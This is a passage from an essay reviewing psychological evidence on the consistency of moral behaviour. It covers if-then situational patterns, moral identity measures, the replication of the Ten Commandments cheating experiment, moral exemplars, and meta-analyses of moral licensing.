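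The recordings provide the least evidence on whether one value lies behind many kinds of act. The fourteen behaviours correlated with one another at only 0.26 on average, counting negative correlations as positive. Counted this way, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.09 among 73 people and about 0.25 among 11. How often someone thanks people is therefore a poor guide to how often she criticizes them, roughly as Doris expected when he rejected evaluative integration.

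Bollich and colleagues say they didn't test consistency across situations. They didn't compare home with work, and they could not rule out that people behaved consistently because their situations stayed the same. They also couldn't measure dishonesty, because cheating is usually silent. Few of the clips were probably diagnostic in Doris's sense, since behaviour such as saying thank you takes little effort.

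### Different at home and at work, every week

Psychologists often use "consistency" in a weaker sense than most people do. They mean that people keep their positions relative to one another, even if everyone behaves differently in different places. The invented figures below show how often three people tell the truth at home and at work, where their rates differ.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
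| **Everyone shifts together:** home / work | 95% / 75% | 85% / 65% | 75% / 55% |
| **Each person has a pattern:** home / work | 98% / 72% | 60% / 90% | 80% / 50% |
| **Average in both cases** | 85% | 75% | 65% |

When everyone shifts together, all three people lie more at work, but Ana is the most honest in both places. A friend who knew her only at home could correctly predict that she would be more honest than her colleagues. When each person has their own pattern, Ben is the least honest at home and the most honest at work, so knowing him in one place would mislead you about the other. The averages are the same in both cases, and if nobody changes, each person's figures will repeat every week.

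Mischel came to think that personality could be found in patterns of this second kind. He and Yuichi Shoda argued that psychologists should stop treating situations as noise to average away. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality* proposes that people have distinctive and stable if-then patterns, doing X when A happens but Y when B happens. Ben lies if his family asks where he has been, and tells the truth if a client asks whether the product works. You can predict what someone like Ben will do, but only if you know which situation he is in.

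Separate context-bound heuristics would produce an if-then pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that a person has them. Ben might have a single concern, such as not disappointing people, and lie at home but speak candidly at work because different things disappoint his family and his clients. Mischel and Shoda themselves looked for the psychological processes behind such patterns. A researcher could test the two explanations by seeing whether Ben lies to a client whom the truth would disappoint.

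In *Virtues in action* (Bleidorn and Denissen, 2015), 83 working mothers and fathers reported on their momentary behaviour by smartphone for ten days, sometimes while acting as a parent and sometimes while doing their job. They sent 4,342 reports, about 52 each. They expressed a wide range of virtue states, and their behaviour changed with their role and was related to how they felt at the time. But each person's average level of virtue, amount of variation and characteristic way of reacting to each role were stable.

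This is good evidence for if-then patterns in moral behaviour, and it counts against the view that a person's values merge quickly. The parents moved between the two roles every working day and had many chances to notice the difference. However, the study covered only ten days and relied on the parents' own reports. A stable difference between roles could also reflect what the roles require, since a patient parent may have good reasons to be a less patient manager.

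### Values at the moment of acting

A person could behave differently in two places even if the same value mattered to her in both. To measure this, Shalom Schwartz and colleagues distinguish value traits, which guide a person over time and across situations, from value states, which guide a single act. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values opposite. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues recorded the value states of 374 people during 13,873 acts to test whether the circle comes from compatibilities and conflicts that people meet as they act.

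In a companion paper, *Behavioral signatures of values in everyday behavior*, Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) asked people what they had been doing and how important various values had been to them at the time. They found meaningful associations between values and everyday activities.

Researchers can look for structure in such data between people, by asking whether those who care more than most about achievement care less than most about helping others. They can also look within one person, by asking whether helping matters less to her when achievement matters more. Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, compared the two kinds of structure, for both traits and states, in samples of 449, 293 and 218 adults, at three times five to seven weeks apart. All the structures were stable over time, and they argue that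 the structure of states within people is the most accurate test of Schwartz's circle.

Their approach looks within individuals, where a unified value would have to act, and it shows that values are organized in the moment, with some rising as others fall. But a person with one value of honesty and a person with several could both show this pattern. People may also justify an act when asked about it afterwards. If Ana has just padded a claim and is asked by phone which values mattered, she may answer "looking after my family" because that makes the act look better. Recordings of speech avoid this problem but can't capture motives.

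### What counts as behaving morally?

In each of these studies, researchers must decide which behaviour is moral. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, ask what it would take to build a "moralometer", a measure that could accurately show which of two people is morally better overall. They say there must be general facts about how good a person is, and the measure must identify the right characteristics as good or bad, weigh them correctly against each other, and apply in the same way to different people and at different times.

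A researcher measuring moral behaviour can fix the criteria in advance or leave them to each judge. Fixed criteria are clear, but they may not suit a person's circumstances. Giving away an unexpected $100 is usually generous, but it is less clearly good if the giver's children need dental work. Flexible criteria allow for this, but one judge may take "moral" to mean chaste and another may take it to mean kind, so it is unclear what the scores measure. Sun and Schwitzgebel say these problems are much less severe when measuring extraversion.

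The recordings of everyday speech show how easily fixed criteria can misclassify behaviour. Bollich and colleagues counted expressing pessimism as a negative moral behaviour, with the example "I doubt this medication will help." Many of their participants had cancer or arthritis. A patient who says this might be discouraging her husband or telling him the truth. If she is usually truthful, the researchers would be counting her honesty as negative moral behaviour.

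Sun and Schwitzgebel also leave open whether overall goodness is a common cause of a person's good acts or only a summary of them. If it is a summary, its parts need not correlate, so some people can still be better than others even though everyday moral behaviours correlate only weakly. The weak correlations do count against the idea that a single general goodness produces all of those behaviours.

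The difficulties are less severe for narrower qualities such as honesty and compassion. A researcher can compare Ana's honesty at home with her honesty at work without deciding how to weigh honesty against kindness. The researcher must still decide whether rounding up a taxi fare and lying to a sister are two cases of the same thing, and Ana may disagree.

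## Does seeing oneself as a moral person make behaviour more consistent?

A person might come to behave the same way at home and at work because she thinks of herself as honest in both places. Psychologists use the term moral identity for how central being moral is to someone's view of who they are. Two colleagues can agree that padding expense claims is wrong, yet only one may feel that she would be a different person if she did it.

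### Two accounts of moral identity

In the early 1980s the psychologist Augusto Blasi used moral identity to explain how a judgment turns into an action. Lawrence Kohlberg's theory tied good conduct to sophisticated moral reasoning, and Blasi thought something had to connect the two. On his account, Ana judges that padding a claim is wrong, and then judges whether she herself must act on that. She will feel she must if being moral is part of who she is. People also want to be consistent with themselves, so if she pads the claim anyway she will condemn herself. Aquino and Reed (2002), in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, quote a stronger statement by William Damon and Daniel Hart, who wrote in 1992 that the centrality of morality to the self may be "the single most powerful determiner of concordance between moral judgment and conduct".

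Even if Blasi is right, Ana's conduct may not look consistent to others. He thought that people's moral identities differ in content, so one person's might centre on compassion and another's on fairness. If Ana's centres on kindness to people she knows, she can pad her claims without being inconsistent with herself.

Aquino and Reed define moral identity as a self-conception organized around a set of moral traits. They treat it as one of a person's many identities. Ana is also a sister, an employee and perhaps a keen cyclist, and she can't keep all of these in mind at once. *Testing a Social-Cognitive Model of Moral Behavior* (Aquino, Freeman and colleagues, 2009) keeps Blasi's idea that people want to be consistent with themselves, but adds that an identity motivates people only while it is accessible, meaning that it is among the few they have in mind. The situation helps determine which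 identities are accessible.

This addition makes the unifying mechanism itself depend on context. Ana may think of herself as honest at dinner with her sister, but as short of money when she fills in an expense form. If her moral self-image doesn't come to mind at the office, she won't notice that padding her expenses conflicts with it. A shard theorist could describe her moral identity as another context-bound heuristic with unusually many triggers. Aquino and Reed expect moral identity to come to mind in more situations for people to whom it matters more, so in their view some people can be more unified than others.

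Aquino and colleagues also made predictions that don't follow from Blasi's account. Because helping others lies opposite personal achievement in Schwartz's circle of values, they argued that having both a moral and a self-interested identity in mind creates tension, and that people relieve it by dropping one, usually the one the situation isn't currently reinforcing. A moral cue should therefore improve behaviour mainly in people with a weak moral identity, because the others already have theirs in mind. A financial incentive should worsen behaviour most in people with a strong moral identity, because it can displace the identity they already have in mind.

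They tested this in four experiments. The cues included listing the Ten Commandments and writing a story with moral words, and the incentives were payments for performance. They measured behaviours such as lying to a job candidate about salary and contributing to a shared fund. They report strong support for their predictions.

A strong moral identity could make people behave better but less consistently. In an invented example, people with a strong moral identity tell the truth 90% of the time without a bonus at stake and 60% with one, while people with a weak moral identity do so 55% and 50% of the time. The strong group is more honest in both conditions, but its honesty drops by 30 percentage points when there is a bonus, compared with 5 for the weak group.

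### Asking people how much being moral matters to them

Aquino and Reed built their questionnaire by asking 228 students to list the traits of a moral person. They reduced 376 answers to 19 traits and kept the nine that at least 30% of the students had mentioned: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. People taking the questionnaire picture someone with these traits, who could be themselves or anybody else, and rate their agreement with ten statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Five statements concern the private side of moral identity, which Aquino and Reed call internalization, and five concern the public side, which they call symbolization.

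| Part | Sample statements |
|---|---|
| Internalization (private) | "Being someone who has these characteristics is an important part of who I am"; "I strongly desire to have these characteristics" |
| Symbolization (public) | "I often wear clothes that identify me as having these characteristics"; a statement that one's hobbies show these traits |

Aquino and Reed's list of moral traits is a little odd, since it includes "hardworking" and many hardworking people are dishonest. They didn't mean the list to be complete, because they assumed that moral traits are linked in memory and that a few common ones would bring the rest of a person's moral identity to mind.

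A more serious difficulty is that hardly anyone denies wanting to be kind and honest. Among 347 university alumni, the average internalization score was 4.6 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the scale does little to separate people near the top. Bock and Tufte (2023) criticize existing measures for inviting socially desirable answers, and note that Aquino and Reed's asks only about moral traits. Aquino and Reed found that people who try to make a good impression did score somewhat higher, but the correlations were weak, at 0.18 for internalization and 0.26 for symbolization. They also gave 124 students a computer task that measures how quickly people pair moral words with "me". Speed correlated at 0.33 with internalization, but only at 0.11 with symbolization, which was not distinguishable from chance.

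The two parts, internalization and symbolization, also differed in what they predicted. When Aquino and Reed asked alumni whether they had volunteered in the past two years, those who scored higher on either part were more likely to say yes. They then arranged a food drive at a high school, where a teacher secretly recorded who gave. Among 145 students, internalization correlated at 0.25 with giving anything and at 0.28 with the number of cans, compared with 0.14 and 0.06 for symbolization. One would expect this if some people mainly want a moral reputation, but the evidence is limited. After Aquino and Reed controlled for age, gender and susceptibility to influence, the link between internalization and giving anything was borderline (p is about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test), though the link with the number of cans remained. Students also brought the food to school, where they might have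 expected the teacher to notice, so the study didn't test what people do when nobody is watching.

### How well does moral identity predict behaviour?

In *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) pooled 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.25. This corresponds to about 5% of the variation in moral behaviour. If scores follow bell curves, someone with a stronger moral identity than most people has a 57% chance of also behaving better than most.

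The size of the correlation depended on how the researchers measured things:

| How the studies measured identity and behaviour | Average r | Share of variance | Chance of above-median behaviour, given above-median identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reported both themselves | 0.25 | 6% | 58% |
| People reported their identity; others reported or observed their behaviour | 0.21 | 4% | 57% |
| Implicit measures, or cues that brought morality to mind (priming) | 0.11 | 1% | 54% |

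People who exaggerate their moral identity probably also exaggerate their good deeds, which would raise the correlation in the top row. But the drop from 0.25 to 0.21 is small, so exaggeration can't explain most of the correlation.

The positive correlation between moral identity and behaviour counts against the view that people only want to look moral. Hertz and Krettenauer discuss experiments by Daniel Batson and others suggesting that people try to keep a good opinion of themselves while avoiding the sacrifices of behaving well. Dana, Weber and Kuang, for example, found that people divide money less generously when the set-up lets them be selfish while still seeming fair. If moral identity were only a desire to look moral, it should not correlate with behaviour. Research on moral licensing, in which good conduct seems to excuse bad, might even suggest a negative correlation.

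The link is still much weaker than Damon and Hart's claim suggests. According to Hertz and Krettenauer, moral identity predicts behaviour no better than other predictors such as moral judgment and moral emotions, and its correlation with behaviour (0.22) is almost exactly the average effect in social psychology (0.21). The correlation also does not show that the identity came first. For example, someone who starts driving an elderly neighbour to the hospital may come to think of herself as a caring person because of it.

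The bottom row of the table doesn't fit well with Aquino and Reed's account. If moral identity affects behaviour when a situation brings it to mind, experiments that bring it to mind should find a sizeable effect, but the studies in that row found the smallest effect in the table. The row covers only ten studies, though, six of which used priming. Hertz and Krettenauer suggest that a brief cue may be weak compared with lasting differences between people, or that one act in a laboratory is too narrow a measure.

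Emotions show a similar gap between general tendencies and single moments. In *Linking moral identity with moral emotions*, a meta-analysis of 57 studies, Lefebvre and Krettenauer (2019) found that moral identity correlated at 0.38 with how people generally feel, but at 0.24 with what they felt at a particular time. The correlation was highest for sympathy, empathy and compassion (0.41) and much lower for moral anger, contempt and disgust (0.16). It was around 0.3 for emotions that people direct at themselves, which are relevant to Blasi's account because it depends on people judging themselves.

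### Better on average or more consistent?

These correlations show that people with a strong moral identity behave somewhat better on average, but they don't measure consistency. If moral identity made people more honest with their families but not at work, a researcher who added up honest acts in both places would still find a positive correlation, even though moral identity would be making people's behaviour less consistent.

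A proper test would measure whether conduct at home predicts conduct at work better among people with a strong moral identity than among people with a weak one. The meta-analysis can't settle this, since it compares average levels of behaviour. It does compare kinds of behaviour, and moral identity correlated at 0.22 with helping others, 0.22 with refraining from harm and 0.24 with ethical conduct in organizations and professions. So moral identity doesn't seem to predict kindness alone. But these figures come mostly from different people, so they don't show that anyone who was kind also refrained from cheating her employer.

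### Does moral identity itself stay the same?

If moral identity makes a person's behaviour more consistent, it should itself be fairly stable. Aquino and Reed gave 148 students their questionnaire twice, four to six weeks apart. Symbolization scores correlated at 0.71, but internalization scores, the better predictor of behaviour, correlated at only 0.49. They concluded that moral identity is not a stable trait and that its prominence varies with context.

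That conclusion may go too far, because some of the instability is noise from a short questionnaire on which most people score near the top. Correcting for the scale's internal consistency, which was 0.77 in these samples, raises the correlation from 0.49 to about 0.64. By 2009, Aquino and colleagues were calling the centrality of moral identity "relatively stable".

*Daily moral identity* (2021) followed 138 people, mostly young women, much more closely. Once a day for 50 days, they rated how important it was to them to be honest, fair and caring. Differences between people accounted for 64% of the variation, and day-to-day changes within the same person for the other 36%. Two ratings by the same person on different days would therefore correlate at about 0.64, and an average over all 50 days would be almost perfectly reliable. The ratings were a little steadier than the momentary reports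 of everyday behaviour described earlier.

Some of this steadiness may come from habit, since a person who has answered "very important" on forty evenings may do so on the forty-first without thinking. But some of the 36% will come from careless answers rather than real change. People who rated these traits as more important also reported stronger feelings of integrity and compassion. This link was stronger between people than within one person from day to day.

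Canadian university students recorded how prominent their moral identity was at particular moments over a week. It changed a good deal with the context, although some students had steadily higher levels than others. Further experience sampling linked these changes to moral and immoral acts in daily life. How much being moral mattered to people at a given moment was more strongly and consistently linked to their actions than how much it usually mattered to them.

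Unlike the meta-analysis, these data contain something like the within-person variable that the consolidation claim requires. But a variable that rises and falls with the situation is unlikely to keep conduct the same across situations. If Ana's moral identity is prominent at dinner and fades when she opens a spreadsheet, that would help to explain why she is honest in one place and not the other. It's also possible that the acts came first, because somebody who has just returned a lost phone is likely to feel that honesty matters to her.

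People's surroundings may also affect how strong their moral identity is. In *The antecedents of moral identity*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) combined 110 studies with 44,441 participants and found that moral identity was strongly associated with gender, personality and the organization a person works in, including its leaders and ethical climate. They interpret the link with organizations as employees learning from role models and norms. If so, Ana might care more about being honest under a different manager. But people who care about honesty may also look for employers who do, which could produce the same associations. Xu and colleagues also cite a finding that narcissists report a stronger moral identity than others. This could be because appearing moral wins admiration, in which case a high score can come from the wish to seem good.

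### Do other people agree?

If Ana thinks she is honest and nobody who knows her agrees, that is some reason to think she is wrong about herself. Pringle, Sun and Carlson (2024), in *What is the moral person like?*, compared people's ratings of their own moral character with ratings by people who knew them, in two samples totalling 458 people. They divided each person's moral character into a part that the person and the others agreed on, a part that only the person saw and a part that only the others saw. They use "moral identity" for the part that only the person saw, which is narrower than what Aquino and Reed measure.

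These impressions were mostly idiosyncratic, and a general tendency to rate people positively strongly influenced them. The part that people and others agreed on mattered most for behaviour. People who scored higher on it tended to be more conscientious and more respected, and gave away more money in a laboratory game. People who scored higher on the part that only they saw in themselves endorsed a range of moral principles more strongly. If Ana rates her honesty well above her friends' ratings, the difference is probably a better guide to the principles she would approve of than to what she would do.

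Agreement is not proof either, because Ana's friends mostly see her outside work. They could share her opinion of herself and share her mistake.

### Reminding people to be moral

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely ran the best-known experiment on reminding people of morality in 2008. They proposed that people cheat for profit, but only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. On this view, people reminded of moral standards should cheat less, because they should find it harder to cheat and still think of themselves as honest.

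In one experiment, 229 participants recalled either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. They then had a few minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. Some participants tore out and kept the page with their work, so they could claim any score they liked. In this group, those who had recalled books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77 (d = 0.48). Participants who had to hand in their work solved about 3.1 whichever list they had recalled, so recalling the Commandments appeared to have eliminated cheating.

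In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, following a plan that the original team had approved. In the 19 laboratories that qualified for the main analysis, with 4,674 participants, people who had recalled the Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than people who had recalled books. The 95% interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which excludes a reduction close to the original 1.45. The effect size was −0.04, in the opposite direction to the original effect, and results varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance. Laboratories with more religious participants didn't find a larger effect.

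Almost nobody may have cheated in the replication, in which case no reminder could have reduced cheating. With books as the neutral topic, people who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than people who could not, a difference compatible with zero. Verschuere and colleagues recommend that future studies use tasks that show clearly whether people have lied.

The failure makes Aquino and colleagues' account harder to accept, though it doesn't refute their experiment with the Ten Commandments, which measured willingness to start a marketing campaign linked to a good cause. They expected moral cues to help people with a weak moral identity and to make little difference to others, so the average over a mixed group should still have moved towards honesty. It didn't, even with more than a thousand people in each of the two groups.

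Mazar, Amir and Ariely's broader idea, that people cheat a little while keeping a good opinion of themselves, could be true even if recalling the Ten Commandments doesn't reduce cheating. Verschuere and colleagues mention an experiment in which people rolled a die in private and reported the result, as in Ana's example earlier. The average report was 3.63, compared with an expected 3.50 if everyone had been honest and 6 if everyone had claimed a six. Many people may have cheated a little, but the average would also have been about 3.63 if 5% of them had always claimed a six and everyone else had been honest.

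### Moral exemplars

The strongest case for unification comes from studies of people who have done a great deal of good over many years. Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 such people, whom they called exemplars, for a book published in 1992, and concluded that the exemplars' personal and moral goals had merged. An exemplar who spends her life feeding the poor doesn't see it as a sacrifice, because it is what she most wants to do. Most people feel some conflict between getting ahead and caring for others. Jeremy Frimer and Lawrence Walker argued that exemplars resolve it by using their ambition to help other people. If that is right, exemplars don't need to keep checking their conduct against a self-image, because their self-interest and their values lead them to do the same things.

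Studies with comparison groups give this some support. According to Aquino and colleagues, Walker and Frimer compared the life stories of people recognized for moral actions with those of demographically similar people, and found that themes of agency (roughly, achievement and influence) and communion (closeness and care) were both more common in the first group. Aquino and Reed mention a smaller study by Hart and Fegley, in which 30 young people known for their commitment to caring for others were more likely than a matched group to describe themselves in terms of moral traits and goals.

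However, researchers chose these people because they had already behaved well. Suppose, with invented figures, that personal and moral goals have merged in nine out of ten exemplars but in only three out of ten other people, and that one person in 10,000 is an exemplar. In a population of a million, 90 exemplars and about 300,000 other people would have merged goals. Interviews with exemplars would make merged goals seem to lead to an admirable life, although fewer than one in 3,000 people with merged goals would be exemplars. To find out whether merged goals make people consistent, researchers would also have to study the people with merged goals who are not exemplars. A matched comparison group includes a few of them, but it shows how common merged goals are, not how they affect behaviour.

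Selection also favours people who are admirable in one respect. A committee that honours someone for thirty years of work with refugees has good evidence that she is stable over time, but very little that she is consistent across situations, because it probably doesn't know whether she pays her cleaner fairly or tells her husband the truth. Walker and Frimer's results suggest that exemplars don't share a single moral personality. People honoured for long-term care were more nurturing and optimistic than people honoured for risking their lives to save somebody, and Walker and Frimer thought that powerful situations had helped to produce the bravery.

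It is also hard to say whether exemplars' personal and moral goals merged before their long commitment to a cause or because of it. After thirty years, an exemplar's salary, friends and reputation may all depend on her cause, and her goals could have merged because what is good for the cause is now good for her. The evidence for merging also comes mostly from what exemplars tell interviewers about themselves. Frimer himself, with Schaefer and Oakes, found in 2014 that people describe more moral goals when they think of themselves as being watched than when they think of themselves as acting. An exemplar talking to a psychologist is likely to think of herself as watched. To avoid these problems, researchers would have to measure moral identity in a large group of young adults, long before any of them were recognised as exemplars, and then record their behaviour in several parts of their lives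 for decades.

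## When does one good deed lead to another, and when to a bad one?

Ana spends her lunch hour showing a new colleague how the office works, then fills in an expense form. Her good deed might make her more honest on the form because it reminds her that she is a decent person, as theories of moral identity predict. Psychologists call this moral consistency. The good deed might also make her less honest, if she feels she has done her share for the day and rounds up a taxi fare. This is called moral licensing, behaving less morally after behaving morally.

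### Credits, credentials and consistency

The psychologists Monin and Miller published the first well-known licensing experiments in 2001. *A little good is good enough*, a later paper on ethical consumption, describes one of them. Participants made an imaginary hiring decision in which the best applicant was African American for one group and white for the other. They then read about a police chief hiring a deputy in a racially charged workplace, and rated whether the job suited a white or a black person better. The first group, who had been able to show that they weren't prejudiced, were more likely to prefer a white deputy.

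Researchers have offered two main explanations for licensing. According to the moral credits view, good deeds work like deposits in a bank account, a comparison used in *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective*. Ana still thinks rounding up the fare is wrong, but in her view the lunch hour she gave away makes up for it. According to the moral credentials view, the good deed changes how the later act looks. If Ana corrected a billing error in a client's favour this morning, she has evidence that she is honest, so she may see the rounded-up fare as a fair estimate.

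*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) sets out the different predictions of the two views. Credentials should work only when the two acts are related and the later one is ambiguous. Credits should carry over from one part of life to another, but fail when the later act is plainly wrong and contradicts the earlier one, because the person would look like a hypocrite. Neither view explains whether people license themselves mainly for the benefit of others or to reassure themselves that they are moral, a question Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010) raised.

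Self-perception theory predicts the opposite, because it holds that people infer what they are like partly from what they do. If Ana notices that she gave up her lunch hour, she may conclude that she is considerate and then try to act that way. The usual evidence comes from foot-in-the-door studies, in which researchers make a small request and then a larger one. In a 1979 study by Foss and Dempsey, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely than others to sign up to give blood.

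### One formula for both

*Does helping now excuse cheating later?*, a study of children, describes licensing as what happens when good behaviour raises people's view of their moral selves above its usual baseline. A simple formula applies the same idea to behaviour:

next act = usual level + k × (last act − usual level)

Suppose Ana's acts are scored from 1 to 10, her usual level is 5, and her last act was a 7. If k is −0.3, her next act will be 5 − 0.3 × (7 − 5) = 4.4, which is licensing. If k is +0.3, it will be 5.6, which is consistency. If k is 0, the last act makes no difference. If her last act was instead a 3 and k is −0.3, her next act will be 5.6. Psychologists call making up in this way for a bad deed moral compensation or moral cleansing.

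If nothing else affects her, Ana returns to the same level either way:

| | Good deed | Next act | Third act | Fourth act | Fifth act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing (k = −0.3) | 7 | 4.4 | 5.18 | 4.95 | 5.02 |
| Consistency (k = +0.3) | 7 | 5.6 | 5.18 | 5.05 | 5.02 |

Licensing therefore doesn't show that Ana lacks a steady value, and it could even make one easier to detect. Suppose mood and circumstances also push each act up or down at random, and the overall spread of her acts is the same whether k is −0.3 or +0.3. With a k of −0.3, good acts tend to alternate with bad ones and cancel out, so an average of 100 acts would estimate her usual level as precisely as about 186 unrelated acts would. With a k of +0.3, she would have runs of good and bad behaviour, and 100 acts would give only as precise an estimate as about 54 unrelated ones.

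The formula doesn't specify where the usual level comes from. A level of 5 could reflect one value or the average of several unrelated reactions. But licensing across different parts of life would be some evidence that they are connected. If helping a colleague makes Ana less careful with her expenses, something must link the two, and separate rules of thumb for each context would not obviously do so. She might, for example, keep a single tally of her good and bad deeds, even though it affects her behavior more in some parts of life than in others.

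It also matters whether a deed changes only the next act or how the person usually behaves. Self-perception theory seems to imply a lasting change, since someone who has learned that she is considerate should still believe it next month. Such a change would be a step towards consolidation. Most of the experiments can't test for it, because they measure the later act in the same session as the first.

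### A shrinking average

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants. On average, people who had done, recalled or imagined a good deed then behaved worse than a comparison group, a licensing effect of d = 0.31. If scores follow bell curves, about 62% of them behaved worse than the average person in the comparison group.

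Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues had reason to be cautious, because their own replications had failed. Their *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014) repeated experiments by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin, who had asked people to write a short story about themselves using words such as "caring" and "generous". In the original experiments, people who used positive words pledged less to charity than a neutral group and, when imagining themselves as factory managers, ran costly pollution filters less. These effects were medium-sized, at about d = 0.6, but each group had only 14 to 17 people.

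The replications involved 105 and 150 students in the Netherlands and 940 Americans online. None of them found licensing, and pooling them with the original experiments gave a d of 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35. Around half of the participants in each replication hadn't written about themselves or had used the words to deny having the traits, but there was still no licensing when they were excluded. The original experiments had found that the writing exercise made people behave worse but, as Ferguson and colleagues point out, Aquino and colleagues had found that the same exercise made people behave better.

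Publication bias could explain why the 91 studies found a larger effect than the replications did. The studies averaged about 81 participants. With two groups of 40, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.44 to be significant. If journals mostly print significant results, the small studies they publish will report large effects even when the true effect is tiny.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, tested this on a similar, slightly larger collection of studies, after first cleaning the data. One experiment with a d of about 0.5 was recorded as 3.2 and 3.5 because the original paper had mislabelled its standard errors as standard deviations. After the cleaning, 76 independent effects averaged d = 0.27.

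Kuper and Bott then corrected the average in two ways. The first method, PET-PEESE, fits a line to the studies' effects plotted against their standard errors and uses it to estimate the effect in a study with no sampling error. This estimate was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The second, a selection model, estimates how likely researchers are to publish a non-significant result and adjusts for the missing ones. It gave a statistically significant 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high. A multi-laboratory replication of Monin and Miller's work, with 3,134 participants, had found a d of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original.

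### Does it matter what the second act is?

Blanken and colleagues had included only studies of licensing. Ferguson and colleagues searched more widely, for any experiment in which people did, recalled or imagined something good and then had a chance to act well or badly. They found 217 effects from 31,242 participants, and the average was close to zero (g = 0.04). That average combines quite different kinds of study, as this table shows, with positive numbers for licensing and negative numbers for consistency:

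| Kind of study | Number of effects | Average g |
|---|---|---|
| The later act was a bad one, such as cheating | 67 | 0.25 |
| The later act was a good one, in a foot-in-the-door study | 37 | −0.44 |
| The later act was a good one, in any other study | 109 | 0.03 |

On these figures, doing something good makes people a little more willing to do something bad but no less willing to do something else good. After helping her colleague, Ana might pad her expenses, but she would still give to the charity collector. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that this may be because cheating is more tempting. It brings a reward, while refusing to donate only saves money or effort, so people have more reason to look for an excuse to cheat. The idea comes from van de Ven and others, who see licensing as a way to rationalize what one already wants to do.

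Even the licensing effect in the top row may not be real. Both methods of correcting for bias reduced it to about zero (−0.04 and 0.004). Ferguson and colleagues treat those figures as a sign that the true effect is smaller than 0.25, not as estimates of its size. The foot-in-the-door effect held up better after correction, although they could not rule out that its estimate is also too large.

In Ferguson and colleagues' tests, the theories predicted the results poorly. Licensing did not appear where the credits view predicted it (g = −0.03), but it did appear where people should have worried about hypocrisy (g = 0.25). Where the credentials view predicted licensing, the researchers found slight consistency (g = −0.16). The tests relied on the rough assumption that failing to do good is more ambiguous than doing harm. When the researchers judged ambiguity directly, the average effect was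 close to zero in all three cases. Drawing attention to people's moral identity, rather than only to what they had done, also made no difference, although Effron and Conway had suggested that this determines whether consistency or licensing follows.

A second meta-analysis in the same paper, with 132 effects and 14,443 participants, found that people who had done, recalled or imagined something bad were then more likely to do something good (g = 0.27). It found no reliable evidence that one bad deed leads to another. If that is right, someone who has lied to her sister is more likely to make it up to somebody than to go on lying, as we would expect if people return to their usual level of moral behavior.

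Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) replicated studies directly instead of averaging published ones. For *Moral Licensing*, a conference presentation, they chose licensing studies at random from the literature and repeated them online, with preregistered plans and samples 2.5 times the original size. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing and 4% consistency. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed consistency and 72% showed neither. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in each direction, so the five cases of consistency are hard to attribute to chance. The two cases of licensing are weaker evidence, especially since one was only marginally significant.

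### Good and bad deeds on the same day

In an experiment, the researcher chooses both deeds and sets them a few minutes apart. In *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) instead asked 1,252 adults about their own deeds. According to Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality*, the participants lived in the United States and Canada and received five text messages a day for three days, at random times between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Each message linked to a survey that asked whether, in the past hour, they had done, been the target of, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act.

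Hofmann and colleagues found that people who had done a good deed were about 5% less likely to do another later that day and about 4% more likely to do something bad, a pattern they call licensing. People who had received a good deed were about 11% more likely to do one themselves, which the researchers call contagion.

The licensing effect is small and has other possible explanations. Someone who drove a neighbour to the hospital in the morning has less time to help anybody in the afternoon. The participants also decided what to report. A person who has just told the researchers about a good deed may find it easier to confess a bad one, which would change what she reports without changing how she behaves. Since the researchers did not assign the deeds at random, something else about the day could have led to both.

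Still, the study has an advantage over most of the experiments. Only about a third of the effects that Ferguson and colleagues collected came from studies in which people actually did a good deed. In the rest, people mostly recalled or imagined one, and imagining that you have volunteered at a shelter may not change your opinion of yourself much.

### With and without an audience

In daily life someone usually sees what we do, if only the person we help. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested whether being observed affects moral licensing. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted the experiments by how closely participants were watched. For example, participants who answered an experimenter directly counted as observed, and those who were alone or online as unobserved.

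Licensing was much stronger when people were observed (g = 0.65) than when they were not (g = 0.13). After Rotella and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the effects were 0.51 and about zero. If people license themselves only in front of others, that would explain why Donnelly and colleagues found little licensing online, but not why they found consistency.

The result for observed people rests on 11 effects from 546 participants, and the interval around the corrected estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.79. A study with about 50 participants needs a d of about 0.57 to reach significance, which is close to what these studies found. Rotella and colleagues saw only weak signs of publication bias, but it is hard to detect with 11 effects. They also report inconsistent figures for unobserved people. Their abstract implies that the data are about nine times more likely if there is no licensing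 in private, but the corresponding figure in their results section is under three.

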